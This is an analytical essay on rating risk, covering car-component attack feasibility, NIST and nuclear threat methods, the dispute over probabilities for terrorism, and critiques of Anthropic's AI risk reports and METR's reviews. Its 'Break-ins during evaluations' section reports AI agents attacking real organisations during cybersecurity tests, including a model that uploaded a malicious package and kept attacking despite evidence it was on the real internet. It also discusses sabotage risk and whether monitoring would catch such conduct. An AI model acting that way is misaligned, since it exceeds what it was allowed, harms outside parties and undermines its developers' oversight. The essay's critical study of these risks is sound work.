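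### Ratings that depend on the assumed attacker

Breier and Hou applied the method to four attacks that require physical access to a component. Three of the ratings depended on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the attack. One of these attacks could receive any of the four ratings. It scored 27, or very low, for the first person to develop it, even with unlimited access. For someone following a published procedure, it scored 11, 15 or 21, depending on access. An owner can work on a car for as long as they like, while a stranger would have to remove and replace a part unnoticed.

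The points are Breier and Hou's own estimates, based on published attacks, so another team might get different totals. Any team's points for time and expertise would still vary with what experts know at the time of the rating. The annex's other two example methods avoid this variation, but they rate every attack that requires physical access as "very low", however badly the component is protected.

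Breier and Hou argue that anyone who rates such an attack "very low" is claiming that the component resists it, even if nobody has checked. They recommend rating how hard the attack would be for someone repeating a published method, since cars can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for published methods to reach other people. They would also assume no resistance until the carmaker has evidence of it, and they ask for test results where the harm is serious and could spread beyond one vehicle. Some well-protected components would be rated as vulnerable until somebody paid for the tests, but this seems reasonable when the alternative is to guess that an attack is hard.

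Because attackers look for the easiest path, the standard's example rates a threat by its most feasible attack path. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the component, while only four involved an attack on its cryptography. This suggests that an assessor who looked only at the cryptography would miss many attack paths, although ten published attacks are not a random sample of what criminals do. Once engineers close the easiest path, a harder one they had set aside may become the easiest left, so they have to rate it again.

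### Whether anyone will try

An easy attack may never happen because nobody wants to carry it out. NIST therefore separates two judgements that a feasibility rating does not. Assessors first rate how likely an adversary is to start the attack, based on intent, capability and targeting. They then rate how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, given the organisation's weaknesses and safeguards. A grid combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood. This is "low" for an attack that someone is almost certain to try but that is highly unlikely to do harm, and also for one that would almost certainly do harm but that nobody is likely to try.

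Those two attacks call for different responses. For the first, the organisation depends on its safeguards and should keep checking them. For the second, it depends on a guess about what other people want, which may change without warning. The overall rating does not show this difference, so it is worth keeping the two component ratings beside it.

NIST gives approximate frequencies for accidents but none for attacks. It rates the likelihood of an accident as "very low" if it happens less than once in ten years, and that of an attack as "very low" if the adversary is "highly unlikely" to start one. NIST explains in a footnote that "likelihood" here means a score based on evidence, experience and judgement, not a statistical probability.

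The guide also has a separate set of labels for the relevance of each kind of attack:

| Label | Basis |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation has seen it |
| Expected | Its peers or partners have seen it |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it |
| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it |
| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it |

Like the grades that Uuk and colleagues gave to evidence on loss of control, these labels describe the support for a scenario rather than its probability. They are easier to apply, since an assessor only has to establish who saw or reported the attack and how trustworthy they are. But a new kind of attack cannot be rated above "predicted" until somebody has used it. An organisation that defends only against "confirmed" attacks may be preparing for methods that a sensible adversary has already given up.

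NIST also allows organisations to drop an attack from further study if they have identified no adversary capable of it. This saves work, but the exclusion's reliability depends on how thoroughly they looked for one, and it can become wrong when a new tool gives more people the capability.

### The nuclear design basis threat

Nuclear regulators specify an adversary, called the "design basis threat", that the operator must be able to defend against. They avoid estimating whether anyone will attack. The design basis threat is the security counterpart of the design basis for accidents, except that regulators don't use a frequency limit to decide what it includes.

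In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public regulation describes well-trained, armed attackers who may have help from an insider, and it also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the detailed figures secret because an attacker could use them to work out what a site was prepared for. It then tests the guards in mock attacks. An operator can learn from these tests whether its defences meet the requirement, but it could not learn this from a likelihood rating.

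NIST's approach suits an organisation dividing a limited budget among many threats, while the nuclear approach suits a site where a successful attack would be so harmful that the operator must be ready even if nobody seems to be planning one. The nuclear operator assumes that an adversary intends to attack, but someone still has to decide how strong that adversary is, and this decision is open to the same pressures as a verdict of "not credible". In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised how the commission had consulted the nuclear industry on changes to the assumed threat, because the process created both an opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it.

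A regulator can leave an attack out of the design basis threat, the threat that guards must defeat, without judging it implausible. When the commission revised that threat in 2007, it left out the deliberate crash of an airliner. It relied on aviation security and the armed forces to prevent such attacks, and on other measures at the plants to limit the damage. But in 2009 it still required the designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft.

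### The dispute over probabilities for terrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to quantify intent as well. Its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment ranked 28 biological agents using event trees, branching diagrams in which experts assign a probability to each branch. The branches included both chance events, such as whether an attack would be detected in time, and the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use.

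A committee of the US National Research Council criticised the use of fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee objected that terrorists can take the country's defences into account when they choose what to do. A probability that experts fix in advance cannot reflect this, so a study that uses one may mislead the people deciding what to defend. The committee recommended models in which terrorists observe the defences and pursue their own goals.

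Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They started from the premise that expected harm is a useful first indicator of risk, and broke it down as

risk = probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × consequence of success.

Their second premise was that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. This applies to an engineer's estimate of the chance of an earthquake too, so they saw no fundamental difference between that and an estimate of the chance of a terrorist attack. Intelligence agencies also have some information about terrorists, and governments must divide their budgets somehow. Ezell and colleagues expected no single method, including event trees, to be enough, and discussed several.

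Brown and Cox (2011) challenged the second premise in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Unlike an earthquake, an attack may depend on the estimate of its likelihood. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, so he chooses the third. The attacks the experts ranked as most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker might trust the experts' judgement of what will succeed and pick the attack they ranked first. Their forecast would then come true, even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

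In another of their examples, which involves no leak, an attacker watches a target and strikes only when his chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker will wait longer and succeed more often than an impatient one against the same defences. The "probability of success if attacked" therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which does not appear in the formula.

Their main example concerns what an attacker may find out in private. The attacker, who wants only to succeed, can carry out attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

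A simple analysis predicts B, so the defender protects heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while light protection against both saves

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.

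Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out about both attacks and prefers A when both would work. The expected deaths that follow from their figures are:

| Defence | Attacker can learn nothing | Learns whether B works | Learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

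If the defender does not know which column applies, Brown and Cox recommend "robust optimisation", which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that defence is light protection against both. It loses more lives than heavy protection against B if the attacker can learn nothing, but it never does very badly.

A team using the simple analysis to screen threats would have set attack A aside, because that analysis gave it a probability of zero. But if the attacker can research B, he turns to A 40% of the time. A team can guard against this mistake by asking what the attacker would do if his preferred attack turned out not to work.

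Brown and Cox overstate their case when they say that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can research both attacks. Their reason is that he may learn that neither would work and give up. Being able to research both does lower the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but it also raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 60% to 100%. With heavy protection against B, the table shows more than five times as many expected deaths when the attacker can learn about both attacks as when he can learn nothing.

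Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations his own article had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that he had refuted none of their examples. They added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

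The two sides seem to disagree less than this exchange suggests. An analyst who foresaw the attacker's research on B could assign B a 60% probability and certain success, and A a 40% probability and a 30% chance of success. The formula would then give the right answer. Brown and Cox themselves accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and blame the mistake on leaving this out. The two sides still disagree about how often analysts know enough about an attacker to do this. Analysts may know a good deal about a group that intelligence agencies have watched for years, but any single probability for an unknown group with a new technology would be close to a guess.

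### The game-theoretic alternative

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do, treats the attack as a response to the defence. The same figures illustrate this if we now assume that the attacker sees the defences, wants to kill as many people as possible and can do no research. If the defender protects heavily against B, attack B would kill an expected 60,000 people and attack A 300,000, so the attacker chooses A. If the defender protects heavily against A, the attacker chooses B and kills an expected 600,000. If the defender protects lightly against both, the attacker still chooses B but kills an expected 120,000. The defender should therefore protect lightly against both.

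The calculation produces the attacker's choice, so nobody had to estimate the probability of either attack. But the analyst has to assume what the attacker wants, what he can see and how well he calculates. An attacker who prefers symbolic targets, or a method he already knows, might choose differently. Analysts can repeat the calculation for several kinds of attacker and keep every attack that at least one of them would choose. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists a bioterrorism model by Parnell, Smith and Moxley that treats the attacker as an intelligent adversary.

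### How AI developers describe attackers

AI developers mostly describe attackers by their skill and resources, and assume that someone will want to cause harm. Their thresholds resemble the design basis threat in this respect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the biological weapons thresholds that six of its members had in May 2025. All six members asked, in some form, whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use such a weapon.

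| Developer | Less skilled attacker | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with a basic technical education, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | None listed |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Currently available research or tools |
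| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | None listed |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 |

Several developers had separate thresholds for stronger attackers. Anthropic's covered state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. Microsoft considered both the attacker's skill and the novelty of the weapon, so helping a low-skilled person with a known threat could be rated as serious as helping an expert with a highly dangerous new one. That makes sense because people with little training far outnumber those with a doctorate in a relevant field, and so include many more potential attackers.

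Anthropic's description is closest to the carmakers' factors because it specifies expertise, money and time. But on the carmakers' scale, an attack that takes a year scores 19 points for time alone, and any further difficulty would make its feasibility "low" or "very low". Anthropic includes attackers this patient in the threat it must guard against. The difference is reasonable given how many people a biological weapon could kill, but it means that a "low feasibility" rating in one field is not evidence that another field should ignore a scenario.

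The Forum acknowledges that developers must decide for themselves what counts as "significant" help. It also cautions that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles, such as gaining access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

### Ratings that go out of date

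Any rating based on skill and time assumes that the attacker has certain tools, and those tools improve. Assessors can easily miss the effect if they compare each new tool only with the one before. Suppose an attack scores 18, 16, 14 and 12 points with the help of four successive AI models, where a lower score means an easier attack. An assessor might well call each two-point drop insignificant, but the total drop of six points moves the attack from medium to high feasibility.

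A fixed baseline year, such as the one in OpenAI's "net new" criterion, makes this accumulation visible. The Forum warns, however, that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible as other conditions change. For example, withholding a model may do little to reduce the risk if every competing product already offers the same dangerous help. A developer deciding on a release would want to compare against both 2021, to measure how far the danger has grown, and today's tools, to measure what the release would add. Researchers who quantify the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks also have to choose a baseline.

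Carmakers have a harder problem because they cannot easily withdraw a car that has been on the road for ten years. Breier and Hou would reconsider how much evidence an attack rating needs whenever the design or the set of possible attackers changes, engineers add a new key or security decision, or someone publishes an attack on a related component. A general improvement in AI tools might not prompt that review, because it can make an attack easier without anyone publishing a new method.

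An assessor can prepare for this by recording the date, the tools that the rating assumes and the points for each factor. A later reader of the example would then see that 18 is five points above the boundary for high feasibility, and that the rating would cross it if a proficient person could complete the attack in a week. Whenever a much better tool appears, the assessor could ask a few people with the assumed skills to attempt a harmless version of the hardest step, and change the points if they finish sooner than expected.

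## How AI risk reports justify a verdict of very low risk

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports in which it judges how likely its Claude models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It states the result in a few words, such as "very low". These verdicts rest on judgement, so a reader has to follow the argument behind one to check it, whereas a carmaker's attack rating comes with points that another assessor can add up again.

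### From pathways to a verdict

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a trial run. They meant only to describe the risk as they found it, so they avoided the term "safety case", which might imply that the company had achieved a level of risk fixed in advance. The report covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It focuses on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began.

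Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report names nine pathways to harm, such as a model undermining safety research or distorting decisions inside a major government. It then makes three general claims that would make every pathway less likely: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it cannot reliably conceal its actions on them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions. The report supports these claims with test results, the model's behaviour in use and its similarity to earlier models. After considering the other obstacles on each pathway, it concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible".

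The three claims work like the barriers around the petrol tank. A model with dangerous goals might be too unreliable to achieve them, and a reliable model without such goals would have no reason to try. The claims can also fail together, because misleading tests would weaken every claim that depends on them.

### What the words commit an author to

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave four verdicts on catastrophic risk, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

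| Danger | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

None of these verdicts has a number attached. "Very low but not negligible" means that the risk is smaller than "low" but still deserves attention. The verdict on automated research leaves out "but not negligible", and it is unclear whether this means the risk is supposed to be lower than for sabotage.

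Anthropic also concluded from the verdicts that its continued development of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Suppose that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 means 100,000 expected deaths a year, and a chance of one in ten million means 100. Someone could call either chance "very low", but a cost-benefit test might well give different results for the two. Anthropic also thought that automated research could put several times as much at stake as the other dangers, so the danger with the mildest verdict doesn't necessarily have the smallest expected harm.

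The wording is also inconsistent. In its section on automated research, Anthropic called the same risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. METR, which reviewed the pilot report, agreed in its summary that the risk of sabotage was "low" and in the body of its review that it was "very low". The inconsistency matters because in August 2026 Anthropic moved a rating from one to the other and presented this as a change in the risk.

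Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research were hard to assess and that its staff had no consensus on them, which gave it a reason to avoid a precise figure. A rough upper bound, such as "less than one in a thousand per year", would have required less agreement and still given readers a specific claim to dispute.

### The argument about automated research

AI models that did most of the research in a field such as energy, weapons or AI itself could speed up progress enormously. Anthropic worried that this could upset the balance of power between nations, that models with dangerous goals could exploit the new technology, and that faster AI progress could make many other risks arrive sooner. It considered effects on this scale "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly all the work people do to advance research in key fields.

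Its argument that the risk was nonetheless very low has roughly this form:

1. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that can fully automate research in some key field.
2. AI research can serve as an early indicator for the other fields.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February, could not replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it was far from automating all of the company's research.
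4. The risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models is therefore very low.

Anthropic applied the verdict both to the risk its own models added and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

The verdict depends mostly on the third step, and much of the evidence for that step had weakened. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average, which does suggest a limit. But on one internal set of research tasks, it scored at or near the maximum on most, so those tasks could no longer be used to find its limits. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only for models scoring below 0.6. Scoring above 0.6 does not show that the model is equivalent, but the test no longer gave a reason to deny it. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that AI progress had been fairly steady over the past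 year.

The remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff on whether better tools were more than 50% likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said that the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They nevertheless estimated that it had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

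### METR's objections

METR reviewed this section and published the result in May 2026. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerns the survey. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer staff could give to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

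Five of the 16 staff surveyed had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting something easier or different, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The survey also told staff that it was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its experiments with software developers had suggested that they can't.

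METR wrote that, judging only by the answers to this question, the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. That range fits the chance that a model could replace a junior researcher better than it fits the chance of a catastrophe. A model that could do one junior job would still be far from able to run a whole research programme, and even full automation would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. But Anthropic did not estimate how much these further steps reduced the risk, so readers can't tell how far below 50% it should be.

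The gaps in the reasoning seem more serious, because a better survey would not have closed them. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this likely but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models with experts in several fields. It also rejected the assumption that only full automation is dangerous. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate massively. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry describe the dangerous capability as the power to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, but the company's evidence dealt mainly with full automation.

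### Accepting the verdict and rejecting the argument

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

A verdict can be correct even when the reason given for it is poor. An engineer might call a petrol tank safe because its gauge looks new. If the cut-off switch works, he is right, but he would have reached the same conclusion if the switch had been broken. Anyone who has to rely on his verdict about the next tank should care more about his reason than about whether he was right this time.

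METR's separate ratings for the reasoning, the information and its own agreement show the distinction. METR was "uncertain" whether the limits on the model's abilities were sufficient to consider the risk low, but it agreed that the risk was very low. It rated none of its objections "critical" because a critical issue is one that makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion, and the outside evidence had already persuaded it. A reader who looked only for critical issues would therefore miss METR's uncertainty about those limits, which is the main finding.

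The outside evidence on whether Opus 4.6 can automate research is fairly good, because many people had a motive to try and a success would have been hard to overlook. However, this evidence accumulated after the model's release, so it could not have justified the decision to release the model.

METR had also agreed with Anthropic in two earlier reviews, but for different reasons.

| Review | Anthropic's verdict | View of the verdict | View of the argument |
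|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | The report's own evidence was enough, although some claims were imprecise or possibly overconfident |
| METR (2026), March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak; weeks of public use without a major incident added confidence |
| METR, May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate without outside evidence |

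METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed several rounds of revision. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR was therefore agreeing with an argument partly because of repairs it had helped bring about. It still advised Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. An engineer's written justification should similarly state the conditions for reopening the judgment.

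By March the main concern was whether Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there might be more. The lack of a major incident in the weeks after release is weaker evidence here than it was for automated research. Anthropic defines sabotage as contributing to a later catastrophe, so a few weeks without a major incident would be expected whether or not the model had engaged in sabotage.

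Three reviews on two subjects are too few to establish a trend. But arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous will become harder to support as models improve, and Anthropic acknowledged in February that this weakness was getting harder to demonstrate.

METR was not wholly independent in this work, because it received confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants to end the general veto in future.

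### Changes in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next full report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. By then the company had the more capable Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research "low" instead of "very low", and was less confident in that rating because models were nearing the top scores on its tests. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

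The doubling matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a doubled pace of progress, attributable to automation, would be an early warning and not the catastrophe itself. This partly answers METR's objection that partial automation could be dangerous too.

Anthropic also introduced a test that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Outsiders can hold the company to that figure next time, which they could not do with the survey. Mowshowitz doubts they will get far, because he expects developers to revise or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

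For sabotage, which Anthropic now treated under the heading of misalignment, the method became more formal. It divided the risk into kinds of misalignment and expressed each as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

It then argued in words that the terms were low or unlikely. The formula shows which judgements matter, but terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" can't be multiplied until someone assigns them numbers. The claims also depended on one another. Anthropic noted that many of its other claims would also fail if models were better at concealment than it believed.

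The total risk cannot be smaller than the risk from any one part. Anthropic rated one part, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this means the overall rating had to be at least "low". Yet Anthropic wrote that its evidence probably still supported an overall rating of "very low". Both ratings can be right only if "low" has two meanings.

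The August rating is also narrower in scope than February's, so the two are not directly comparable. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes innocent mistakes.

Anthropic changed one earlier verdict because a premise had been false. In February it had listed automatic filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons and had called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. In August Anthropic raised its February verdict to "low". METR's review of the February report could not have caught the error because it did not cover the sections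 on weapons.

No outside organisation had formally reviewed the August report when it appeared. Anthropic had allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request such reviews since April. The trust had not asked for one, according to Mowshowitz.

### Break-ins during evaluations

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the best known incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation.

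OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. According to a letter from the US Congress that draws on Anthropic's replies (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

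Mythos 5's behaviour concerned Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic altered the record to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. According to an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

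The incidents weaken the premise that a developer would notice harmful behaviour in time. In the August report, Anthropic argued that a model would probably be caught if it attempted or planned a serious harm. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic didn't notice its own models' break-ins until another company's trouble prompted it to look. That lapse was in checking test records, while the monitoring in Anthropic's argument mainly covers staff use of the models. The lapse is therefore a reason to want evidence that the monitoring works, but not proof that it fails.

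The incidents also weaken the idea that serious harm requires a model with dangerous goals of its own. According to the companies and METR, the models were mostly trying to do well in a test or understand how it was scored. The claim that they lack persistent dangerous goals may well still be true, but it is less reassuring if a model can attack real organisations without such goals. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's list of pathways focuses on intentional harm, whereas he regards most of what went wrong at OpenAI as incidental.

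The record of use without incident is also less reassuring, although the February verdicts concerned Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models in Anthropic's incidents were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The break-ins are therefore not direct evidence against those verdicts, and they provide little evidence about whether AI can automate research.

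Nor does a break-in that stops short of catastrophe refute the claim that catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose that a developer expected one break-in every 20 years and thought that one in 10,000 would lead to catastrophe. The yearly chance of catastrophe would be

0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005,

or one in 200,000. After three break-ins within a few months, it might revise the rate to three a year, which gives

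3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003,

or about one in 3,300. The estimated risk is 60 times higher, although no catastrophe has happened. The figure of one in 10,000 has barely been tested, because three break-ins would very probably have ended without catastrophe even if the true figure were one in 100.

Whether the new estimate is still "very low" depends on what Anthropic meant by the phrase. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty, including the chance that its argument is flawed. That is a judgement about how strong its knowledge is, which readers can't see from the word "low" alone. In February the company had described the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". If it had used a similar phrase in August, with a rough upper bound, readers would have known whether it now thought a catastrophe more likely or was only less sure that one was unlikely.

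## Quantitative risk assessment of rare events

Quantitative risk assessment replaces ratings such as "low" and "very low" with numbers. Analysts break a rare accident into events common enough to have left records, estimate how often each happens, and combine the estimates. This works best for equipment with a long record of failures, such as pumps and valves, and is harder to apply to software that has never failed or to attackers using a tool less than a year old.

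### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. In an invented example, a plant unloads liquid ammonia, which becomes a toxic gas when it escapes. The unloading hose breaks once in ten years. Either of two automatic valves can stop the flow, and each fails to close one time in 100.

| Path | Frequency per year | Outcome |
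|---|---|---|
| First valve closes | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | Small release |
| First valve fails, second closes | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | Small release |
| Both valves fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | Large release |

The frequencies add up to 0.1 because every hose break must end in one of these three ways. A large release happens about once in 100,000 years.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure (here "both valves stay open") back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate and, when the probabilities are small, adds them at an OR gate as an approximation. Suppose each valve stays open if its mechanism sticks (probability 0.009) or if the gas detector that should trigger it misses the leak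 (0.001). Each valve's probability of staying open is then about 0.01, the figure used in the event tree.

Tracing the causes may reveal that both valves take their signal from the same detector. Both then stay open if that detector misses the leak, or if both mechanisms stick:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108.

The large release now happens about once in 9,300 years, eleven times as often as before. Adding a third valve on the same detector would reduce the release's frequency by only about 7%, while giving each of the two valves its own detector would reduce it by about 90%. An engineer can use that comparison even if the hose breaks three times as often as assumed.

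*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system.

### Different teams at one ammonia plant

The inputs to these calculations leave a lot of room for judgement. In the European ASSURANCE project, several teams of risk analysts separately assessed the same ammonia plant, and their frequency estimates for some accidents differed by orders of magnitude. The teams had not all chosen the same accidents to study, and they used different failure data, assumptions and models.

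Modest disagreements are enough to produce a gap like this. Suppose a second team assesses the invented plant above. It thinks that the hose breaks once in 30 years and that each valve fails one time in 300, and it doesn't notice the shared detector. Its estimate for the large release is

(1 ÷ 30) × (1 ÷ 300) × (1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.00000037 per year,

or once in 2.7 million years, about 300 times rarer than the first team's corrected figure. With a screening threshold of one in a million per year, the first team would keep the accident and the second would drop it. Decades without a large release would not show which team was right.

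### What failure-free testing can support

Engineers can test a valve repeatedly to find out how often it sticks. If it has never stuck, they can still put an upper limit on its failure probability. Suppose the true probability of failure is p in each trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

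(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) A valve that closes 3,000 times out of 3,000 therefore probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The same rule works for hours of operation. A manufacturer would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to support a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, the figure aircraft regulators use for catastrophic failures. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines 340 years, running day and night.

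In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long testing would take to reveal a failure in software that controls aircraft and reactors. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A program that exactly met this target would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce the first failure.

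They also considered three ways to shorten the wait. One is to extrapolate from the bugs already removed. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that rarely has to do anything. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so its testing can't be sped up much.

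The third is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would very rarely fail together. But programmers working from the same specification may misread the same sentence. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, because observing the joint failures would take as long as testing a single very reliable program. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

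Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for T hours without a failure. On a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

T ÷ (T + t).

A program that has run for ten years without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another ten without failing. An assessor who already had good reason to trust the program could be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such reasons exist, but doubted that any could support a figure as low as 10⁻⁹.

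### Evidence other than tests

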